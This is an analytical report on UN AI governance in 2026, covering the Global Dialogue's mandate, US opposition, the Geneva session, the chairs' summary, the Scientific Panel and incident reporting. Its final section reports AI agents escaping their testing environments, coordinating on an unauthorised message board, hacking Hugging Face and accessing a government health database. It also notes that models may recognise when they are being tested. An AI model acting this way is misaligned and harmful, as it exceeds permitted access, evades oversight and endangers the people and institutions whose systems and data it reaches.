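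Travel also depends on donations. Paragraph 11 of the final text replaced February's "active measures" with an encouragement to states, companies, foundations and other donors to offer travel support for people from developing countries. Every government has the right to attend, but the UN doesn't have to pay for a Pacific ministry that can't afford the flights. A donor that offers to pay may be a technology company whose products are under discussion. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, a useful safeguard that revision 2 lacked. Mishra and Manger also wanted clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money, but the resolution contains none.

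### How long the mandate lasts

Three paragraphs affect how long the Dialogue will last, and they are not fully consistent. Paragraph 5 provides for a meeting "annually" and gives no end date. Paragraph 6 names only two sessions, one in Geneva in 2026 alongside the ITU's summit and one in New York in 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology. It provides for the Dialogue to be held there "initially", which implies that other sessions could follow. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the terms of reference during the Compact's review.

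Specialists at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took the narrow view that the Dialogue was mandated to meet only once more after the Geneva session. That is the safer assumption for planning, because the second session is the last one with a place and a year. But the resolution has no expiry clause, and a government that wanted a third session could cite the word "annually" and the President's standing invitation to appoint chairs for "each Dialogue". If the Assembly made no decision, both sides would have an argument, but a session without a host conference, a date or an agreed source of staff would be hard to hold.

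Revision 3 made the Dialogue's future less certain than it had been in revision 2. Under revision 2 the Assembly "shall" review the Dialogue, which obliged states to examine how it was working but took its continued existence for granted. In the final text the review is optional, and states may use it to decide whether the Dialogue continues. Because the word "initially" and the alternation between cities were added in the same draft, this looks like a compromise between states that wanted a permanent forum and states that wanted the option to end it, though the drafts don't confirm it.

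Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue's second session, in New York, as coinciding with the Compact's review, but the resolution schedules the review for the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens four months later, in September 2027. A third annual Dialogue would take place in 2028 and, under the alternation rule, in Geneva. To hold it on schedule, states would have to decide early enough in the Assembly's session to leave time to organise it. The Scientific Panel's members serve until February 2029, so without a decision, the Panel could still be producing an annual report with no Dialogue at which to present it.

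### How states divided over a UN role

In adopting the resolution, the Assembly's members agreed to meet to discuss how AI should be governed. Rahimi-Midani overstated this at the time by describing the resolution as a consensus of all 193 members on how to govern AI. CSIS calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator".

The supporters wanted different things from it. The Group of 77 and China emphasised sovereignty, capacity-building and the full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the rules. According to the United Nations, the EU, represented by Denmark at the adoption, had prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups. A month later the Latvian foreign minister, Braže (2025), welcomed the Dialogue on the EU's behalf at its launch. These positions are compatible as long as the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. They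 would conflict if it had to decide who may be present when governments draft a text, or whether experts or ministries choose the evidence. Iran, for instance, insisted that selecting the Panel's experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

China's support also served its rivalry with the United States. CSIS argues that China sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership in AI. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms that countries develop by consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls. CSIS may be right about China, but its argument doesn't explain why so many other governments wanted a UN forum. At the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm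 from a few countries and companies holding so much power, and Panama's wanted an international regulatory framework, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

The United States objected at that debate, the day before the Dialogue's launch. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's press account has "centralized control *in* global governance", a narrower objection, since one could oppose central control and still accept some global governance. His later remarks support the broader version. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he repeated that the United States "totally" rejects global governance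 of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). His government nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration.

American officials gave several reasons for their position. Kratsios argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". CSIS traces that position to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained of burdensome rules and of Chinese influence in international bodies. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, the American representative urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

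The claim that the Dialogue exceeds the UN's competence is the weakest of these. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, which includes economic and social cooperation, and the United States had itself brought AI to the Assembly in 2024. The Dialogue controls nothing, so the objection to central control makes more sense as a worry about where the Dialogue might lead. Revision 3 foresaw an Assembly resolution on AI governance, and several governments were openly asking for regulation. An official who thought such rules would be harmful had a reason to resist even a small first step.

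American policy is also less absolute than Kratsios's phrase. In September 2025, NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying that the country would "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. The government stayed away from the launch on 25 September, but Microsoft and Meta spoke there, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American plan. In July 2026 a White House adviser spoke at the first session, so the United States used its right to take part in a forum whose legitimacy it disputed.

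Few governments have joined the United States in open opposition. In the vote on the Panel's members, only Paraguay also voted no, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside Russia and China, as Newsday reported. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian nominee but supported the Panel itself. The vote is an imperfect guide to how states would vote on the Dialogue, because it was about the Panel and 72 member states recorded no position. Still, continuing the Dialogue would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States would have trouble blocking. It could more easily stay out of the 2027 consultations. CSIS concluded that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", and common understandings on AI would also be less relevant if they excluded the United States, which has three-quarters of the leading computing power.

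## What the first UN dialogue did, and who had influence there

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, compared with the 90 that had signed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. They included at least ten of the 68 countries that were party to none of the texts or groups counted above, and all ten had a minister address the meeting. It is much harder to trace anything in the chairs' summary to these ministers.

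A country can influence a forum only if it is allowed to attend, turns up, gets a chance to speak and changes the outcome by speaking. Universal membership guarantees only that every country is allowed to attend.

### The consultations

The chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent about eight months preparing the session. From January they consulted governments and others online and in person, and asked for written submissions. They received more than 1,500, according to Tanner and colleagues. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. Aneja and Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India.

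The regional share is less impressive than it sounds, because African and Asia-Pacific countries make up 56% of the UN's members, and more than three-quarters of the world's people live in Africa and Asia. But it is a big change from the Bletchley Park summit, whose guest list included almost no African organisations.

The form let respondents choose up to four of the resolution's seven topics as priorities for urgent action, as the reply from the OECD (2026) shows. Only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Tanner and colleagues.

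The ranking presumably reflects how many respondents ticked each topic. If so, it measures how widely they shared a priority, but not how strongly they felt about it, and a government that ticked capacity-building could also have ticked safety. The difference is still plausible, because most UN members are developing countries, and a government without computing power or trained regulators will probably want those before a safety standard it cannot check.

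The submissions don't seem to have changed the structure of the session much. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs drafted a note on themes while they were still asking for submissions. The note put AI's opportunities first and AI divides second, and the final programme kept that order. The draft may have reflected earlier talks with governments, so it doesn't show that the chairs ignored everyone. The UN's website for the session has a section for all the written submissions, so outsiders can compare them with the result, which they couldn't do for the New Delhi declaration.

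### Which countries came

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had formally invited heads of state and government by 23 April, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026). Governments then had a little over ten weeks to choose a delegation and arrange travel.

Accounts of the session differ on how many countries attended. The highest figure, 193, is the number of states entitled to attend. The UN used it on the registration page before the session. At the opening ceremony, Guterres said that 193 nations were stepping through an open door together, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*. Tanner and colleagues repeat the figure as if every member state had attended.

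The figure of about 170 countries also dates from the opening day. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the ceremony that more than 4,000 people had registered and that more than 170 countries were represented. Tammsaar also mentioned 170 countries to reporters that day and said of the UN's 193 members, "we are not yet there", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants.

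The United Nations itself counted 163 delegations, which matches the numbers that accompanied the chairs' summary in September. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. In July, Tammsaar had cited more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 organisations. All the totals were lower in September, so the July figures probably covered everyone who had registered and the September ones only those who took part. Some countries in the higher country count may also have had a company or charity there but no government delegation.

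At least 30 UN members therefore did not attend. The UN's totals don't name the countries, so it isn't possible to say which ones were absent. Ministers from all ten countries mentioned above (Bahrain, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Iraq, Malawi, Mali, Namibia, Somalia, Uganda and Zimbabwe) spoke on the second afternoon, so those countries attended. No Pacific island state spoke that afternoon, but some may have attended without speaking or spoken at another session.

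Even if all 30 absent states were among the 68 countries that had joined nothing else, about 38 of the 68 would still have come. So the Dialogue reached more than half of those countries.

Tammsaar told reporters that Guterres had mentioned more than 100 countries with "no involvement whatsoever in AI affairs", and that this had motivated the chairs to bring in as many countries as possible. Guterres's claim is evidently one of the exaggerated versions of the Advisory Body's count of 118.

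### What the United States did

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, gave a statement for the United States on the second afternoon. A chair introduced her as the country's "high-level representative", according to the UN's transcript of that day's plenary, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Tanner and colleagues call US participation working-level, which is a better description, since Germany, India, Indonesia and the United Kingdom all sent ministers.

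Aneja and Gupta nevertheless write of "the absence of the United States", then describe it as "outside of or peripheral to the Dialogue". "Peripheral" is roughly accurate. Some of the confusion may come from the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, which the United States did skip. Axios (2025) called that event the first Global Dialogue.

Strickland said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. She offered to share American AI with partner countries and hoped this would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". In the transcript, which breaks off before the end of her statement, she mentions neither the UN nor the Dialogue.

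This fits the position a State Department official took in June. The official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on harms that have actually occurred, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The American government seems to have joined the dialogue to promote its own approach, with little interest in strengthening the forum.

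### Who got to speak

Governments could make statements in two plenary sessions, which lasted two hours on the first day, according to the United Nations' programme, and 90 minutes on the second. On the second afternoon, 26 countries and the EU spoke, averaging three minutes and 20 seconds each, including introductions. At that pace, the two sessions had room for about 63 speakers, fewer than four in ten of the 163 delegations. A chair then closed the list and apologised to those who had not been able to speak. Delegations could email their statements to the organisers, who would publish them online.

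Of the 26 countries that spoke that afternoon, 11 were African, eight were from the Asia-Pacific group, six were Western, and one, Chile, was Latin American. Somalia and Malawi had the same kind of slot as Germany and the United States, and seemingly the same time limit, since the transcript breaks off mid-sentence for both Somalia and the United States.

Nearly all the speakers were ministers. UN speaking lists usually run in order of rank, and the more than 60 ministers in Geneva could have filled almost all the available time. A country that sent one junior diplomat therefore probably attended the plenary without getting to speak.

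Such a country also missed some of the discussion, because the four thematic sessions ran in parallel pairs. On the first afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and AI divides took place at the same time. The UN's totals don't include the size of each delegation, so it is unclear how many governments had to choose between sessions. The totals also don't include how many people received travel support, though the UN's website had a page on support for participants. The resolution requires donors to make their contributions public, so some information about this support ought to exist.

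The thematic sessions gave governments another chance to speak. After an opening discussion, member states and other participants who had signed up in advance could make remarks, according to the UN's description of the first session. UN agencies facilitated, as the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* shows for the session on safety. Governments and other participants could also apply to co-chair a session, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. But governments had to offer a minister, a head of state or government, or another high-level representative, and the UN's extended deadline was 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting. Well-staffed ministries could meet these conditions more easily than others. The invitation does not show whether this affected who chaired the sessions, which would require a list of the chairs.

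The closing plenary had fewer speakers and gave each more time. The three keynote speakers were Iceland's president, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and a representative of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. Smith's speech is about a thousand words long in the transcript, more than twice the length of a typical minister's statement. He used part of it to argue for developing countries, saying that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI but only 15% in the Global South. Still, Microsoft, which faces a large part of the regulation under discussion, had more time to set out its views than Chad or Mozambique did.

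One of the four people on the panel that followed represented a government. She was Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, who had already given a national statement. The other three came from the UN, the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The two institutes are non-profits that work on AI policy.

### What reached the chairs' summary

Participants could speak at the session, but they had no right to be included in the chairs' summary, its only official result. The UN described remarks in the thematic sessions as material "for consideration", and López told reporters that the chairs would "compress" the submissions and discussions into the text. The summary came out on 8 September and runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). To represent every submission, it would have to cover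 an average of more than 80 per page, even if it included nothing else.

The chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. In brief:

- **Opportunities and risks.** AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- **Divides.** Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Sustained investment and stronger cooperation are essential.
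- **Human rights.** Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- **Cooperation.** No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring different approaches together.

Comparing these areas with what participants had asked for gives a rough measure of influence. Before the session, the Global South Alliance (2026), a civil society coalition, wanted agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should accept. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted a targeted agenda grounded in international law, including human rights law. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association in Washington, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments".

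Both coalitions and three others then made further requests in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which appeared more than five weeks before the chairs' summary. Guterres's own requests, made earlier in his opening speech, included common safety baselines for frontier AI, a pledge by companies to protect children, a global fund for AI capacity, and disclosure of AI systems' carbon, water and land footprint.

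| Request | Who made it | Treatment in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Governments' top priority in the submissions | One whole area and part of another |
| Safety of AI systems | Top priority of most other groups; Guterres | General mention of risks, and harm to children |
| Protection of children | Guterres and several governments | Named as a particular concern |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres, Pakistan, Zimbabwe | "Sustained investment", with no fund |
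| Red lines | Global South Alliance; the five coalitions | None |
| A precautionary approach as the baseline | The five coalitions | None |
| AI's environmental footprint | Guterres; the five coalitions | None |
| Equal footing for companies | CCIA | A general call for multistakeholder engagement |

The four areas of convergence reflect the governments' main priority more than anyone else's. The words "safety" and "safe" do not appear in them, although safety was the theme of one of the session's four thematic discussions. The full summary covers more subjects than these four paragraphs, and a list of convergences should leave out subjects on which participants disagreed. But the omission is surprising, because almost every government that spoke on the second afternoon could have accepted a general sentence about safe AI.

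Developing countries got investment into the chairs' summary, but not the specific measures they wanted. Pakistan's minister called for progress on the global fund and said inclusion without investment is "an empty promise". Zimbabwe's minister also supported the fund. The chairs agreed that investment is essential, but in the four areas they don't say who should pay or how much. According to CADE, the summary also notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

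The speeches in Geneva may not have produced the emphasis on capacity. The four areas closely follow topics that the General Assembly had listed in 2025, and the first repeats one of them almost word for word, so the chairs could have written much of this before the meeting. If developing countries shaped the emphasis, they probably did so mainly in 2025, when the Group of 77 held out for a stronger text on capacity.

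Child protection is the clearest addition, since it isn't one of the resolution's seven topics. Guterres raised it near the start of his speech, and the EU, Indonesia, Iraq, Pakistan and the United States all raised it on the second afternoon. Three weeks earlier, the G7 had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online. Tammsaar called it a subject on which governments could put aside their political differences. That probably explains its place in the summary better than any one speaker's influence does.

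The point that countries need more than access may be another addition. The Maldives' minister told the second plenary that the AI divide lies in people and skills, "not only in access to tools", which is close to the chairs' wording. But the Scientific Panel's report had made much the same point the day before. Readers can't trace such a phrase to one source unless the chairs say where they got it.

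### Where governments disagreed

Tammsaar said at the opening that the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them. The Center on International Cooperation reads the summary as a guide to where views converge and to the "gaps still to close". The governments' statements show that some of these gaps are wide.

Participants disagreed about whether AI needs binding international rules. Bahrain's minister said his country was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, on a global AI treaty. Mali's minister wanted an international framework with clear rules that protect developing countries' rights. Strickland's defence of voluntary cooperation is hard to reconcile with either position. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum". It isn't one, but the phrase suggests that some governments want more from it than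 its mandate allows.

Governments also differed on what should come first. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Germany's minister said that safety and security have to be there from the start. These positions would lead to different budgets and timetables for regulation, but they don't directly contradict each other, because Germany was describing how companies should build AI, while Indonesia was describing what governments can manage.

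An EJIL: Talk! article compared how the written statements dealt with human rights. The statement of the Group of 77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building also do not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The article concludes that countries are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights.

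This is probably too strong. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, and so do India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Somalia, whose ministers all mentioned human rights on the second afternoon. More than 130 governments have to accept a Group of 77 statement, so it leaves out many things that individual members support. The omission does show that human rights are not a shared priority for the group. That would matter in a negotiation, because the group's text would be the starting point for most developing countries.

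### What the critics said

The five civil society coalitions welcomed the session as an important start, and many of their criticisms were about how it worked. In their report, published by the Global Network Initiative, they argued that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that discussion of human rights was uneven, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to confirm speakers properly, and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted people who could not attend or take the floor to have another way to contribute.

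López told reporters that it is "not easy to organize something for the first time", which is a reasonable excuse for a confused speaking list at a forum's first meeting. The chairs could also point out that the 1,500 written submissions let people contribute from home, but this is a weaker defence because contributors can't tell what the chairs did with their submissions. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that people from civil society, companies, universities and international bodies at a separate meeting in Geneva also wanted more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and the inputs.

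Women gave 11 of the 27 statements in the second government plenary, but the complaint about women's representation is partly about content. The coalitions also wanted governments to treat AI-generated sexual images and other abuse of women as safety failures, and to require studies of how a system affects women before anyone uses it. The claim about Indigenous Peoples is harder to assess, because the UN's totals don't separate their organisations from the rest of civil society.

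There was little direct exchange, largely because the chairs chose to use three and a half hours of the two-day meeting for speeches that nobody could answer. They had to ration time among 163 delegations, and governments expect to make national statements. More time for discussion would have meant fewer of these statements, and the countries that have nowhere else to speak might have been the first to lose their slots.

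Aneja and Gupta praised the consultations and the choice of two smaller countries as chairs, but made the more basic criticism that the Dialogue treated more access to AI as desirable in itself. They argued that the emphasis on opportunities and capacity draws attention away from who profits when AI spreads, and from whether AI works in development projects at all.

The chairs have a good defence for putting capacity-building on the agenda, since governments ranked it first and a forum created to represent them can hardly overrule them. But that ranking doesn't show that the governments are right about AI, and their priorities may differ from those of the people they govern. Civil society groups in developing countries also sent many submissions, and most groups other than governments put safety first.

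They also thought the Dialogue rarely identified who was responsible for the harms under discussion, and that AI in war and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The mandate excludes military AI, which is enough to answer the criticism about war, but it doesn't exclude police surveillance or the conduct of particular companies. The chairs could have named firms or practices in their summary without anyone's approval, although they would have risked losing the cooperation of governments and companies before the second session.

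Finally, Aneja and Gupta objected that other forums have already documented many of the harms, and that the Dialogue can't turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They wanted it to move towards mandatory disclosure and red lines. Their complaint is arguably about the resolution, which gave the Dialogue no such powers. The Dialogue can still do some practical things without them. López pointed to a voluntary online hub where governments and organisations submit existing projects and look for partners. More than 20 countries have also nominated centres to a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, which, like the hub, is useful but doesn't hold companies to account.

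EJIL: Talk! questions whether the session was a dialogue at all, since "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and participants need a shared understanding of the problem. It found little common ground on human rights, and little discussion in the statements of which forum should stop AI from endangering peace and security. Opening positions are to be expected at a first meeting, since governments have to hear each other's before they can look for common ground. But the format of the government plenaries supports the criticism, because three-minute statements read out one after another are monologues.

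The one subject the article finds promising is universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern the conditions of that access. It argues that this suits the UN's work on development and could produce actual commitments. Aneja and Gupta see the same focus on access as one of the Dialogue's main faults. The two views still overlap, since both include support for countries controlling how AI enters their societies, and the chairs also wrote that access alone is not enough. The main difficulty is cost, because a company that wants customers can provide access, but regulators, local data and public computing power need money that no government pledged in its statement on the second afternoon.

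Specialists who discussed the session privately two weeks later were also divided, according to Tanner and colleagues. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. Both views can be right, because the opportunity is worth having even if nobody has managed to use it yet. A fair test would be whether a specific proposal from a country such as Malawi or the Maldives ends up in a text that other governments have to accept.

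## How the parallel processes connect, overlap and compete

A country such as Malawi would not have to win its argument in every forum if the forums took up each other's work. Its proposal could begin at the Global Dialogue, go on to the next AI summit and end up in an OECD standard. For that to happen, the same officials have to be able to attend each meeting, and governments need evidence that they all accept. Commitments made in different forums have to be compatible, so that a ministry isn't working with two definitions of the same thing. Somebody also has to carry results from one forum to the next, and governments there have to take them up. In 2026 the forums came closest to meeting the need for shared evidence and were much worse at passing on results.

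### Six weeks of meetings

Between mid-June and late July 2026, governments held eight sets of meetings on AI in four places. The dates come from IISD and Tanner et al.

| Dates | Meeting | Place | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian | Members and invited guests |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington | Members and affiliated countries |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue | Geneva | All UN members |
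| 6–10 July | WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development | Geneva | All UN members |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good summit | Geneva | All UN members |
| 16 July | Signing of the WAICO agreement | Shanghai | Founding members |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance | Shanghai | China's guests |
| 23–25 July | Digital meetings of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies | Shanghai | Mainly APEC members |

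Sending one official to each meeting would have required 24 days of attendance, though no country belonged to every group. Lesotho, which signed the WAICO agreement, could have attended the three Geneva meetings, the signing and the Shanghai conference, for a total of 16 days of attendance in a little over two weeks.

The hardest day for a small mission (a country's permanent diplomatic office) was 7 July, when a government needed four people to cover all the meetings. The Dialogue held its sessions on safety and on human rights at the same time, while the WSIS Forum was in its second day and AI for Good was opening.

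States put the Dialogue beside an existing conference to save on travel, and one flight to Geneva did cover three meetings. But a ministry with a single AI specialist still misses most of the discussion when the meetings overlap. The 2027 arrangement looks better, because the UN plans to hold the Dialogue back-to-back with its forum on science and technology, so one person could attend both.

### Two scientific reports and one chair

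Governments have two international assessments of AI to draw on. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. The UN's Scientific Panel published its first report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

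| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The UK government, after the Bletchley summit | The General Assembly |
| Who writes it | More than 30 writers under the chair | 40 members appointed for three years |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members and the Assembly appoints them |
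| Secretariat | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | The UN's digital office |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members* (2026) reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel. The members chosen come from 37 countries, seven of which were among the 118 in the Advisory Body's count: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda. None of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report was among the 118. The Panel therefore draws on a wider range of countries than the Safety Report's advisers do, although its members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments.

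The United States has distanced itself from both the Safety Report and the UN Panel. It nominated an expert for the first Safety Report, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, but it is not among the countries with nominees for the second. At the UN, it forced a vote on the Panel's members and lost. According to the UN record of that meeting, the American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves room to accept a Panel constituted differently. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless members of the Panel.

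Bengio's two roles have helped to divide the work between the Safety Report and the Panel. His team narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that it would complement the Panel. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. This is the clearest case so far of one process changing its plans to suit another. The new edition came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), nine days before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, so the team made the change before the Panel could begin work.

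However, the overlap means that agreement between the Panel and the Safety Report, while useful for diplomacy, is weaker scientific confirmation than agreement between two groups that had worked separately. At least two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites it for several of its main claims. Specialists at the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the forums converging on a shared list of AI risks, partly because of the two reports.

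### What the Panel found

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and some models may recognise when they are being tested. There is also no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow instructions. Governments therefore face what both reports call an evidence dilemma: if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

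The Panel also found that very few actors develop advanced AI. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Companies developed 91% of all these models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Some of the most useful material concerns people whom frontier developers rarely think about. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A report confined to frontier risks could easily omit these problems, which is a fair argument for having the second assessment.

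The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. It was less careful about the number of countries left out of AI governance, crediting the figure of 118 to UNCTAD and describing those countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", which exaggerates the Advisory Body's finding. The error is small, but it concerns the UN's own research on who takes part in AI governance.

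### The dispute over independence

Governments already disagreed about the Panel's independence when they negotiated its mandate. Tony Oweke, who took part in the talks for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

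Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI Panel, so they left it to write its own. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments set the procedures and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a full assessment takes six or seven years. The AI Panel is much quicker and freer, but its readers have less information about how it reaches its conclusions. In February the British representative at the Assembly urged the Panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules.

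*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Panel still hasn't explained this. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It also includes no declarations of members' interests, although Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of capture. Nor do they oppose the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended it.

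This criticism seems right. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but readers can't learn from that promise which members own shares in an AI company or receive a grant from one. Publishing the declarations would take very little effort.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of smoothing over scientific disagreement, which is only partly fair. On jobs, for example, the Panel reports both an American finding of a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data showing almost no effect. But the report presents only the 40 members' "broad consensus", so readers can't see where the members disagreed.

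The Panel's independence from the UN has received less attention. Oweke reports that governments wanted the secretariat to draw on a wider group of agencies than the UN's digital office alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, and UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs, three of them from UNESCO. Staff who helped with drafting answer to the Panel on content, which partly protects the Panel's independence.

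The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the Panel's work. Yet the United Nations report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed global fund may help. Both statements are mild and may well be correct, but they favour the organisation that houses the Panel. A published method would be most useful for statements like these.

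The Safety Report has a similar weakness, because one government commissioned it and that government's institute provides much of its secretariat. Its writers had full discretion over the content, but the Panel had the same discretion.

### One issue in several forums: AI incidents

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Scientific Panel described the case in a short September brief. Later that month Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

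Governments elsewhere have an obvious interest in hearing about such cases quickly. Incident reporting is on the agenda of many forums, though in different forms:

| Forum or law | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, 2024 | Governments could describe incidents to each other at a UN dialogue | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | Binding; the EU has deferred its high-risk rules by 16 months |
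| OECD | A database of incidents and a way of classifying them | Voluntary |
| G7 | Leaders discussed sharing incidents at Évian | Discussion |
| California's law SB 53 | Reporting rules for four categories of risk | State law |
| United States and China, 2026 | A narrow deal on AI incidents | Bilateral |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | Nothing in the chairs' four areas of convergence | None |

The forums have made some progress on definitions. Tanner and colleagues report efforts to encourage use of the OECD's classification alongside the G7's updated reporting framework for companies. They also report coordination between New York and California on what counts as an incident. Without a shared definition, one regulator might count dangerous medical advice from a chatbot while another counts only cyberattacks, and their totals would not be comparable.

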